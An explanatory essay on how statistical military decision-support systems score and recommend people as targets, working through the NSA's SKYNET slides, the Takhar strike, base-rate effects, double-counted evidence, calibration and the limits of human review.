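# Explaining and reviewing lethal recommendations from statistical military decision-support systems

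## What these systems do and what is in dispute

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and advises a person, who formally makes the decision. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance and war games, and some also use it to help choose whom or what to attack. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes three functions: describing a situation (by flagging relevant reports, for example), predicting what may happen next, and recommending an action. In targeting, a recommendation names a person or a place as a possible target.

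*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Programs that follow fixed rules always return the same answer for the same inputs. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone who doubts the result can check it by repeating the calculation.

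Newer systems are harder to check in that way. Developers train a statistical model on large numbers of examples, and the model picks up patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, says in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the data can include satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and phone signals. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe one possible use as predicting whether someone has ties to a terrorist organisation, or how senior he is in it, from his contacts with other people in the network.

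### How they differ from autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks the target and also carries out the attack. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, from the United Nations expert group that negotiates on such weapons, gives a working description of one as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening in those tasks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), similarly covers weapons that "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

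The difference matters most when the machine is wrong. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks him unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. A person who cannot challenge, correct or disregard the output does little more than delay the process. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can do these things.

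The American Patriot missile system can fall on either side of the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons, depending on a setting. It detects and selects targets, and an operator decides whether to engage them unless it is in "auto-fire" mode, when it engages without the operator. Some scholars also distrust the word "support". Nadibaidze and colleagues use it because it is the common term, but warn that it assumes the software strengthens human judgement, which still has to be shown. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, go further and argue that these systems already take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and so can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

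Diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. Their talks in November 2026 ended in an agreement that left open whether any future measures would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The draft description of autonomous weapons excludes software that leaves the choice of target to a person. The United Nations has begun a separate effort on military uses of AI in general (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, October 2026).

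### Where the software enters targeting

Before a strike, armed forces find possible targets, identify them, check the intelligence and approve the attack. NATO doctrine divides this work into finer steps, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Political guidance first sets which kinds of target may be considered. Staff then locate people and objects of interest and build a file on each. Quality control tests the intelligence in the file, and validation determines whether the person or object is a lawful target. Staff nominate and rank those that pass. Immediately before the attack, the people carrying it out must confirm that what they are about to hit is the validated target. Urgent targets go through a much shorter sequence with the same criteria.

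An autonomous weapon works only at the end of this process, but decision-support systems can be used at almost any stage, to list candidates, rank them, track a target, suggest a weapon or estimate the damage afterwards. The early uses deserve the most attention. A system that ranks candidates influences which ones the staff look at, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, and when a file begins with a recommendation, any mistake in that recommendation reaches everyone who handles the file later.

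Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, notes that a system working from records creates two separate tasks, which older procedures seldom combined. A soldier who meets someone in the field usually has to establish only whether this person belongs to the enemy force, or whether he is a particular individual the soldier is looking for. A records-based system first classifies a person in the data as a likely member of an armed group, and later somebody, or some other software, has to establish that the man at a certain address is that person. Each task can fail separately, so the wrong man can be killed even when the classification is correct.

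The steps differ for people and places. The Israeli system Lavender, as Wood and colleagues describe it from press reports, ranks people, while Gospel, also Israeli, evaluates buildings, tunnels and other objects. A place does not move, so an analyst can often look at it again, although its use may have changed since the last report. Mistakes still happen. During the Kosovo war, NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to Wolf, NATO mistook the embassy for a different building; nobody had judged an embassy to be a lawful target.

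Membership of an armed group is harder to observe. Many fighters wear no uniform and try to avoid any other reliable outward sign of membership. A system for identifying them has to rely on things that tend to accompany membership, such as contacts, phones and changes of address. None of these makes a person a lawful target. They matter only as evidence that he belongs to the group.

### Why armed forces want them, and why critics object

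Modern surveillance produces more material than analysts can read. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The other main attraction is speed. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. By then his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Cooper added that humans would always make the final decision.

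None of these figures measures accuracy. Twenty people with software may make more or fewer mistakes than 2,000 without it.

The hope of greater accuracy therefore needs its own support, and it has serious defenders. The ICRC, which is wary of these systems, accepts that careful use could give commanders fuller information, help them choose weapons that do less incidental harm, and alert them to the presence of civilians or protective emblems. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why such a system must misclassify more civilians than people do without one, and overworked, tired analysts also make mistakes.

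Critics raise several objections, some of which could hold even if others fail. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. One of its arguments is that armed forces are fielding systems before anyone has reliably established how they perform, and so are testing them on the battlefield. Another is that a force that chooses a faster method, leaving itself less time to verify targets, cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. That argument would hold even for a fairly accurate system. A third is that the law requires an assessment of particular circumstances, while the software produces a statistical inference.

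The ICRC adds that opponents in war change their habits, often deliberately, so a model that fitted their behaviour last year may fit it badly now. It also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and about officers who become a "human rubber stamp". Speed and trust in the machine reinforce each other. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that the quick target selection American officials prize also alarms many outside observers. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported similar warnings from a hearing in Washington in September.

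Wood and colleagues share some of these concerns, including that a ranked list lets people offload the decision about who might live or die. But they argue that a criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another. Software that translates intercepted radio traffic, for example, can fail on a local dialect, which is a different problem from those raised by a scored list of names. The objections apply most strongly to systems that recommend people as targets.

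Cooper and his critics agree that a person approves each strike. They dispute how much that approval is worth, and abstract arguments about "human control" do little to settle this.

### A fictional case

Suppose an armed force is fighting a group whose members wear no uniform. Its analysts have records on people they believe are members, labeled "member", and on people they believe are civilians, labeled "not a member". A model trained on these labeled records gives everyone else in the data a score between 0 and 1. The more closely a person's record resembles those labeled "member", the higher the score. Someone has set a threshold of 0.90, and the system recommends anyone who scores above it.

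One man scores 0.95, because of two links, that is, recorded associations with other people, devices or places:

- **Link A:** he belongs to a messaging group that includes known fighters.
- **Link B:** he uses a phone number that a fighter once used.

The system recommends him as a possible target. The example leaves open whether he is a fighter. If he is not, the recommendation is a false positive.

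A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that he is a fighter only if about 95 in every 100 people with that score turn out to be fighters, and the number alone does not guarantee this. People choose the threshold, and in doing so they choose which mistakes to tolerate. Wolf illustrates the trade-off with a group of people who show every sign the system looks for. Suppose 99% of them are real targets, but only half of all real targets show every sign. A system that requires every sign then misses half of the real targets. If the commander relaxes the requirement, the system finds more of them but also recommends more civilians.

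The ICRC states that the principles of the law of war apply to AI as to any other means of fighting. One of these principles, the rule of distinction, allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The duty to verify applies to the particular person or thing under attack. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, gives the example that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Similarly, knowing that members of an armed group are lawful targets does not establish whether a particular man is a member.

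**Are the links evidence that he is a fighter?** The messaging group may exist to plan attacks, or it may be for a street, a football club or a large family that includes fighters. The fighter may have handed over the phone number along with a job to do, or the phone company may have reissued it to a stranger. Even if most people with these two links are fighters, there is still the question of whether that is evidence about this man in particular or only about the people the system has grouped him with.

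An explanation of a score can be entirely accurate about the model without adding any facts about the man being scored. Suppose the screen also shows that link A contributed more to the score than link B. The officer reviewing the case now knows which link affected the score more, but not what the group is for or when the phone number changed hands. The explanation might still help her decide which record to open first, though she would be wrong to count it as more evidence.

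**What would a reviewer have to do before approving or refusing?** Wolf distinguishes an operator who rechecks the system's data, perhaps asking only "Does this look right?", from one who applies a further test that the system did not use. For this man, rechecking the data would mean finding the date on which the fighter gave up the number and reading what the group's members write to one another. A further test might be a report from an independent source that places him in the fighting, or at work in a bakery every day. The reviewer needs time, access to the underlying records and the authority to refuse. An officer with a few seconds and the figure 0.95 has little basis for refusing.

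## How linked data becomes a recommendation

People or software first turn raw records into a file about a person. The system then links that file to other files, compares it with examples that people have labeled, and gives it a score. A mistake at any step carries over into the next, and usually can't be seen in the final score.

The best documented example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that analysed Pakistani phone records. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two sets of slides about it. The more detailed set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes an attempt to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. The slides are old, but they give counts and error rates for several versions of the model.

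### Matching records to people

Phone companies record numbers and devices, so SKYNET's basic unit was the "selector", an identifier such as a phone number or the identity code on a SIM card. To link a selector to a person, somebody has to decide who was holding the phone, and when.

A former drone operator for the US military's Joint Special Operations Command, speaking anonymously, told The Intercept (2014) how hard it can be to match a phone to a person. Some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards. Others did not know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends, spouses and children. Some Taliban leaders had their men put all their SIM cards in a bag at a meeting, mix them up and leave with different ones. The operator also credited phone tracking with taking out networks behind bomb attacks on American troops.

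A wrong match can lead forces to kill the wrong person, as in an air strike in the Afghan province of Takhar in September 2010. US special forces believed they were killing Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011) concluded that they had killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was campaigning in a parliamentary election. A researcher later found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him.

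*Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (emptywheel, 2011) quotes Clark's report on how the analysts went wrong. Information from a detainee led them to Amin, and they mapped the phones around him. Amin had been calling a number in Kabul, and the analysts came to believe that he had taken over that number's SIM card and started calling himself Zabet Amanullah. They had treated a link between two men as proof that they were the same man. When Clark asked the officers about the real Amanullah, they said they had been targeting the telephones, not a name.

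The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports that NATO maintained it had hit a Taliban commander, while villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers believed the strike had killed ten civilians. Clark considers the evidence against the military's version overwhelming.

Analysts made this mistake without any statistical model. Software that merges records automatically can make it too, and the merged file may look more incriminating than either man's own. The opposite mistake is to split one person's records between two files. The reviewer may then receive a file without the record that would have cleared the person.

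Names cause both kinds of error. One journalist, whose case comes up below, appears as "Ahmed Muwafak Zaidan" on an NSA slide, as "Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan" in the press and as "Ahmad Zaydan" in translated letters by Osama bin Laden. A program that matches only identical spellings would treat him as three people. Somebody has to choose how much difference the program allows, and allowing enough to link these three spellings will also merge some strangers with similar names.

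### Joining people in a network

The system next joins files that share a detail, such as a call, an address or a night near the same phone mast. The second set of leaked slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (published in 2015), lists what analysts wanted to know: who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, who else was in the area when he arrived, and who left shortly afterwards.

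Analysts also looked for phones "one or two hops" from a suspect. One hop is direct contact, and two hops is contact with one of the suspect's contacts. If everyone had 50 contacts, up to 2,500 people could be within two hops of a single suspect.

A suspect's brother, landlord and mechanic are all one hop away in the network, whatever the reason for the contact. Errors also spread through the network. The NSA's procedure was to find common meeting places, collect the phones present at the time, search for shared contacts, and then repeat the steps with the phones it found. If analysts attributed a phone to the wrong man in the first round, that man's relatives could be added in the second.

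With SKYNET's courier model, the analysts wanted to find "different people using phones in similar ways" instead of following calls outward from known couriers. A person who had never been in touch with a suspect could therefore score highly if his phone's movements and calls resembled a courier's.

### Deciding who counts as a member

Each label that a model learns from is an earlier human judgement, and the model cannot distinguish good judgements from bad ones. In training, a man labelled because a hostile neighbour denounced him counts as much as a man captured in battle.

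Somebody also has to define the category. "Member" could mean only people who fight, or also those who drive, cook or collect money for the group. Armed forces sometimes widen such categories considerably. Common Dreams (2011) reported that officers from the special forces unit behind the Takhar strike told Clark they regarded anyone found with a targeted person as an insurgent too. Clark asks whether it is lawful to assume a civilian is a combatant merely because they are close to a target.

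There is no public evidence that anyone trained a model on records from those raids. If someone did, the "member" examples would include drivers, cousins and dinner guests. The model would associate being near a fighter with membership, because the officers' rule had labeled people that way, and would recommend more people for being near fighters. If strikes on those people produced further "member" records, the next version of the model would be trained on an even wider category.

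### From labels to a score

The simplest kind of model adds up the facts in a person's record, giving each its own weight:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

- Each **x** is one fact, written as a number. It might be 1 if a link exists and 0 if it does not, or it might be a count of journeys.
- Each **w** is the weight of that fact, meaning how far it raises or lowers the score.
- **b** is the starting score of someone for whom every x is zero.

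For the man in the fictional case, say that b is 0.05, the weight of link A (the messaging group) is 0.50 and the weight of link B (the phone number) is 0.40. He has both links, so his score is 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.90. If the phone company reissued the fighter's old number to him and someone corrects the record, his score drops to 0.55 and the system no longer recommends him.

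Developers do not usually pick the weights by hand. A computer searches for the weights that bring the scores of the labeled examples as close as possible to their labels. One common method is to minimise this sum over all the examples:

Σ (yᵢ − scoreᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if analysts labeled person i "member" and 0 if they labeled him "not a member". The formula doesn't include whether he really belongs to the group, so a model can fit its examples perfectly while reproducing every mistake in the labels.

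At best, then, the score estimates the chance that a person with this record would be labelled "member". That equals the chance that he is a member only if the labels are right and the examples resemble the population the armed force applies the model to.

### What the SKYNET slides show

The NSA team had 80 features, which are measurable facts about how each phone was used and where it went. Examples are the number of different phone masts a phone connected to and its average number of incoming calls a day. The companion slides list other signs that analysts considered suspicious, including frequently changing SIM card or handset, frequently switching the phone off, and receiving calls but making none.

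The team ran its models on about 55 million selectors, or identifiers, seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. A person with two SIM cards could count twice. The team's examples of couriers were seven pairs, each a phone number and a SIM identity. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist* describes these as seven known terrorists, but the slides do not give the number of people who used them.

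To test each model, the team removed one pair at a time, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly the removed pair scored. For comparison, the team used randomly chosen Pakistani selectors (100,000 for the more successful method) and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

It tried two methods. The first averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other selector by its closeness to that average, called the centroid. The second was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts selectors by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and a selector's score reflects how many trees classify it as a courier.

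The results below are for a setting at which each method missed half of the known couriers. "Tasked" selectors are ones the NSA already had under surveillance.

| Method | Ordinary selectors wrongly flagged | Tasked selectors in the top 500 | Tasked selectors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Centroid, "outgoing" features only | 43% | not given | not given |
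| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers plus examples from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The random forest performed far better than the centroid. Its false-positive rate of 0.18% means that it wrongly flags about 180 of every 100,000 selectors, or about 99,000 across 55 million.

The miss rate, the other half of the result, is much less reliable because it is based on only seven pairs. Half of seven is three or four, and finding one more or one fewer pair changes the rate by about 14 percentage points. The team also reported a mean reciprocal rank of 1/14 for the final version. This measure is the average of 1 divided by each hidden courier's place in the list. If the test used the same seven pairs, one pair in second place would be enough to produce that figure, even with the other six far down the list.

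Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test on similar grounds. He told SC Magazine, for *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, that random forests are a good method, but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Popular Science quotes his harshest remark, that if the NSA had used the same records to train and test the model, its assessment was worthless.

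The condition does not hold for the couriers, because the team held out each pair from training in turn. The slides do not make clear whether it also trained and tested on separate ordinary selectors. If it did not, the forest was trained on the same selectors it was supposed to reject in testing, and the published false-alarm rates are too low. Ball's complaint about the number of examples stands either way, because seven pairs cannot represent all the ways couriers use phones.

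The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008% in the last row of the table, but that row also used a broader definition of "courier". To get more examples, the team searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone identifiers in them. It then kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A report can contain the word "courier" without establishing that a particular phone belonged to one. Selecting examples by their travel also helped determine which travel patterns the model would associate with couriers.

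The team took the 21 tasked selectors in the top 500, many times more than chance would produce, as a sign that it was "on the right track". But the count measures agreement with earlier decisions about whom to watch, and the NSA watched people for many reasons. The Intercept (2015) reported that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

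### The journalist near the top

The highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was attributed to "PROB" Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. "PROB" apparently means "probably", so even the match between phone and man was uncertain. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as working for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" belonged to neither group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received recorded messages from him, and his work required him to meet people the United States was hunting. Letters from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda members saw him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with.

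His phone may well have behaved like a courier's, but the model could detect that correctly without showing why he travelled. The slide also included a watch-list number for him, so the government had apparently listed him before the model scored him. The presentation contains no evidence for that listing. An analyst who saw the high score and the watch-list entry together might have taken each as support for the other, although the man's reporting could explain both.

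### What is not known about its use

No public record connects a SKYNET score to a strike. The NSA team called its results preliminary, and the companion slides list the courier models as one tool among several, with a person reviewing the travel reports. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used information about the people SKYNET identified. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people said. He was speaking about American practice in general and did not say whether SKYNET played a part.

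Zaidan sued, alleging that SKYNET had led the government to put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he had not plausibly connected SKYNET's list to the kill list. *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* (Klehm, 2021) reports that his fellow plaintiff, a journalist who had survived five bombings in Syria, lost on appeal for lack of standing, the legal right to bring a case.

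### Pictures and combined sources

Image recognition also relies on labeled examples, but its labels usually refer to something visible. If a model marks a shape in a satellite picture as a rocket launcher, a trained analyst can look at the same picture and disagree. But an analyst who reviews a man's phone records sees only the journeys and calls that the model used, and still has to work out what they mean.

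Data fusion combines reports from several sources, such as a phone signal, a drone video and an informant's tip, into one account of a person or object. It can expose errors, for instance when the video shows a child carrying the phone. It also raises the matching problem again, since a person or a program has to decide whether all three reports concern the same man.

Fusion can also make evidence look stronger than it is. The former drone operator told The Intercept that a strike required at least two sources of intelligence, but that both often involved NSA data. In Yemen, he said, a phone signal located the target and aerial video provided the confirmation. Such video can confirm that a person is where the phone is, but it does not identify him unless analysts know something else about his appearance or habits. A White House spokeswoman told the same reporters that American assessments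 never rested on a single piece of information, but several pieces are weaker evidence if they all begin with the same phone.

### Choices inside the settings

Some of the most important decisions in this process look like technical details. One is the choice of comparison group, which affects the measured accuracy. The NSA team's early experiments with the centroid gave an equal error rate of 10–20%, meaning that at one setting the method missed that share of couriers and wrongly flagged the same share of other people. Performance became "much worse" when the team compared the couriers only with selectors seen in Pakistan and never outside the region. Ordinary people in the same places as couriers are harder to tell apart from them than people elsewhere.

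Zaidan's top ranking likewise depended on a filter. His selector ranked first among those that had travelled to two particular cities, and the slide does not show where it ranked among all 55 million.

The cut-off is another such choice. An armed force can recommend everyone above a fixed score, however many people that is, or only the 500 people with the highest scores. In the second case, whether a man is on the list depends partly on how many others score higher than he does, and the number 500 may reflect how many files the staff can handle more than how strong the evidence is.

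The heading on one slide describes the central trade-off: the false-alarm rate is very low "if we're allowed to miss half of them". Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people on the list. about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies* describes SKYNET as a way of finding new people to watch, and notes that some surveillance targets may become drone targets. An innocent person wrongly put under surveillance loses his privacy, but the agency can drop him later. An agency that chose its threshold for surveillance could pass the same list to people planning strikes without changing any settings.

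## How often a recommendation is wrong

The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the armed group whom the model wrongly flags as members. A commander with a list of recommended people needs a different figure, the share of people on the list who are not members. Even a model with a low false-positive rate can produce a list made up largely of non-members if the base rate, the share of the whole population that belongs to the group, is low enough.

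### From error rates to a list of names

Suppose a system searches the records of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 of whom are members (a base rate of 3%). It finds 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table also shows the results if it wrongly flags 5%.

| | 1% of others wrongly flagged | 5% of others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members on the list | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Others on the list | 9,700 | 48,500 |
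| Share of the list that is wrong | 26% | 64% |
| Share of all classifications that are right | 98.7% | 94.9% |

Precision, the share of recommendations that are correct, is 74% in one case and 36% in the other. Accuracy, in the bottom row, stays high because most people are not members and the system correctly does not recommend most of them. A system that recommended nobody would have an accuracy of 97%, higher than that of the 5% version.

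Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore warn, in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, that it generally makes no sense to compare accuracy between samples with different base rates. They are writing about medicine, where the problem is familiar. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening in a population where 1% of women have the disease. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a negative result for 90% of healthy women, but only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. People often overlook the effect of the base rate, a mistake called base-rate neglect.

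The rarer the category a system is meant to find, the larger the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites a rough calculation that screening for terrorist plots could produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real one. Couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders must have been a tiny share of Pakistan's phone users, so even SKYNET's false-alarm rate of 0.18% would probably produce far more false alarms than correct matches.

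### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works for one person and one piece of evidence. It is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A base rate of 3% means odds of 3 to 97. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of members with the evidence ÷ share of others with it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the table's first case, the "evidence" is that the system flagged someone, which happens to 90% of members and 1% of others, so the ratio is 90. Multiplying 3/97 by 90 gives odds of about 2.8 to 1, or a probability of 74%, the same precision as before.

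Now take the man in the fictional case, with his messaging group (link A) and his phone number (link B). Suppose that half of all members have link A, and so do 5% of other people. The link is ten times as common among members, so it multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose link B does the same, and that the two links are independent: within each group, having one makes a person no more likely to have the other. Then:

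3/97 × 10 × 10 ≈ 3.1, or about 76%

Counting the people gives the same answer. A quarter of the members (7,500 people) have both links, and so do 0.25% of the others (2,425 people). Of those 9,925 people, 76% are members.

The base rate has a large effect on the answer, and in a war nobody knows it exactly. These are the results for other starting points:

| Base rate | After one link | After two independent links |
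|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 3% | 24% | 76% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

An officer who knows about the two links but has only a vague idea of how many members live in the area cannot tell whether the man is probably a fighter or whether the chance is about even.

### When two links are really one

Suppose the messaging service identifies its users by phone number. The fighter joined the group, then gave up his number, and the phone company reissued it to the man. The group's member list still shows the number, so the system records links A and B from a single fact. Link B adds no new evidence, so the odds should be multiplied by ten only once, and the chance that the man is a member is about 24%.

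*Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) gives the general version. If members show a certain sign at rate r and non-members show it at rate q, then n independent sources that all report the sign multiply the odds that a person is a member by (r/q)ⁿ. If the sources are copies of one another, they multiply the odds by r/q, regardless of n.

Most links fall in between. A fighter's brother may be in the family messaging group and may also have inherited the fighter's old phone. Kinship therefore makes civilians more likely to have both links than they would be if the links were independent. If 1% of non-members have both, instead of the 0.25% that independence implies, the chance that someone with both links is a member falls from 76% to 44%, even though each link by itself is as informative as before.

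For measurements with normally distributed errors there is a formula for these in-between cases, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote from earlier work. If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent sources. If the man's links were correlated that strongly, they would multiply the odds by about 21 instead of 100, and the chance would be 40%.

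Counting each source once, the obvious remedy, can discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to language models that combine reports, and two of the models followed it almost perfectly. When reports from the same source actually had independent errors, those models' estimates moved further from the correct answer. There is therefore no safe default, and somebody has to find out why the two links occur together.

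A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats her own evidence and a machine's as independent when they overlap, and so mistakes agreement for corroboration. An officer who finds the man's phone records suspicious and then sees a high score computed from the same records makes this mistake if he treats the score as separate evidence.

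### What a score of 0.95 would have to mean

A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies at every level. In symbols, P(member | score = s) = s.

The man's score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. To raise the odds from 3 to 97 to that level, the evidence would have to multiply them by about 614. Two independent links of the assumed strength multiply them by 100. If the model had no other evidence, the score is about 19 percentage points too high, or about 71 points too high if one link repeats the other.

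One common reason for such a gap is the mix of training examples. Flores and colleagues note that developers of medical models often train them on groups more evenly balanced than the patients they later meet. Imagine that the analysts trained their model on equal numbers of members and civilians, and that 0.95 was perfectly calibrated there. To move the score to a population with a different base rate, convert it to odds and multiply by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. The old odds were 1 to 1, so:

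19 × 3/97 ≈ 0.59, or about 37%

(This differs from the 76% because a score of 0.95 on half-and-half data implies a likelihood ratio of 19, and the two independent links had a combined ratio of 100.)

The correction needs a decent estimate of the new base rate. It also assumes that members and civilians each behave as they did in the training data, and that only their proportions have changed.

Medical studies show how large these errors can be. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicted heart complications in children with Kawasaki disease in two Chinese cities. The complications occurred in 2.4% of patients in one city's group and 9.7% in the other's. Because of this difference, the model's scores didn't match the actual rates, and the researchers corrected them by adjusting the model's baseline. *An explainable and leakage-aware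 machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that ranked new patients well, with a score near 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 the model predicted.

Good ranking could still help analysts choose which files to read first, even when the scores are far too high to take as probabilities. Conversely, a model that gave every adult in the example a score of 0.03 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not rank them.

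*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an old US Air Force test in which developers gave a target-recognition program images from a different sensor at a much steeper angle. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

### What a sample check establishes

The most direct way to measure a list's precision is to investigate a random sample of its recommendations and count how many are correct. This needs no base rate and no assumption about how links combine. GZERO Media reports that sources gave a figure of 90% for the Israeli system Lavender, and a figure like that could come from this kind of check.

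If analysts check 100 recommendations and find 90 correct, the 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, is roughly 83% to 94%. On a list of 10,000 names, that means between about 600 and 1,700 are wrong. This range uses the Wilson method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples, along with Bayesian methods. In the paper's simulations with 100 cases, the usual textbook interval, which is supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time.

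Even the better interval assumes that the cases are independent. If 40 of the 100 people came into the system through one misattributed phone, the analysts have learned less than they would have from 100 independent cases.

The result applies only to the list they sampled. If commanders lower the threshold, or use the same model in a district with fewer members, precision will usually fall. Within a single list, people just above the threshold are normally more likely to be listed by mistake than those at the top, so the 90% average may not be accurate for either group. Checking who belongs to the group also doesn't test whether forces find the right man, which Wolf treats as a separate task. If 90% of the names are right and forces then find the named man 90% of the time, only 81% of attacks reach a man who was correctly listed.

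Then there is the question of who decided that the 90 were correct. Checkers make mistakes too, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction for them, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (observed share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of real members whom the checkers accept, and q₀ is the share of non-members whom they reject. Suppose they accept every real member but also half of the non-members, perhaps because they see only the records that produced the score. An observed rate of 90% then means a true rate of 80%, because if 80 of 100 people are members, the checkers accept those 80 and 10 of the other 20. Checkers who demand strict proof will instead reject some real members. To use the formula, an armed force needs some cases where it knows the truth by other means, and those are hard to find in a war.

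### When the label itself is wrong

This kind of correction doesn't help if the checkers apply the wrong definition. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. It seemed well calibrated for both Black and white patients when judged by costs. But Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. When researchers compared the scores with actual health needs, they found large racial disparities.

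The label "member of an armed group" has the same problem. GZERO Media cites a person who worked alongside Lavender's developers, and according to whom its training data came partly from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff "aren't considered militants". If a model trained on such labels recommends a ministry clerk, a checker who uses the same broad definition will mark the recommendation correct, and measured precision will stay high.

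### When the population changes

War changes both the base rate and the habits that a model relies on. *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (2025) used phone locations to estimate that Kyiv had a net loss of about 2 million people early in the Russian invasion. A model trained the month before would have been applied to a population in which many people were moving house, leaving their usual contacts and appearing in new places. Targeting systems may treat such frequent moves as suspicious.

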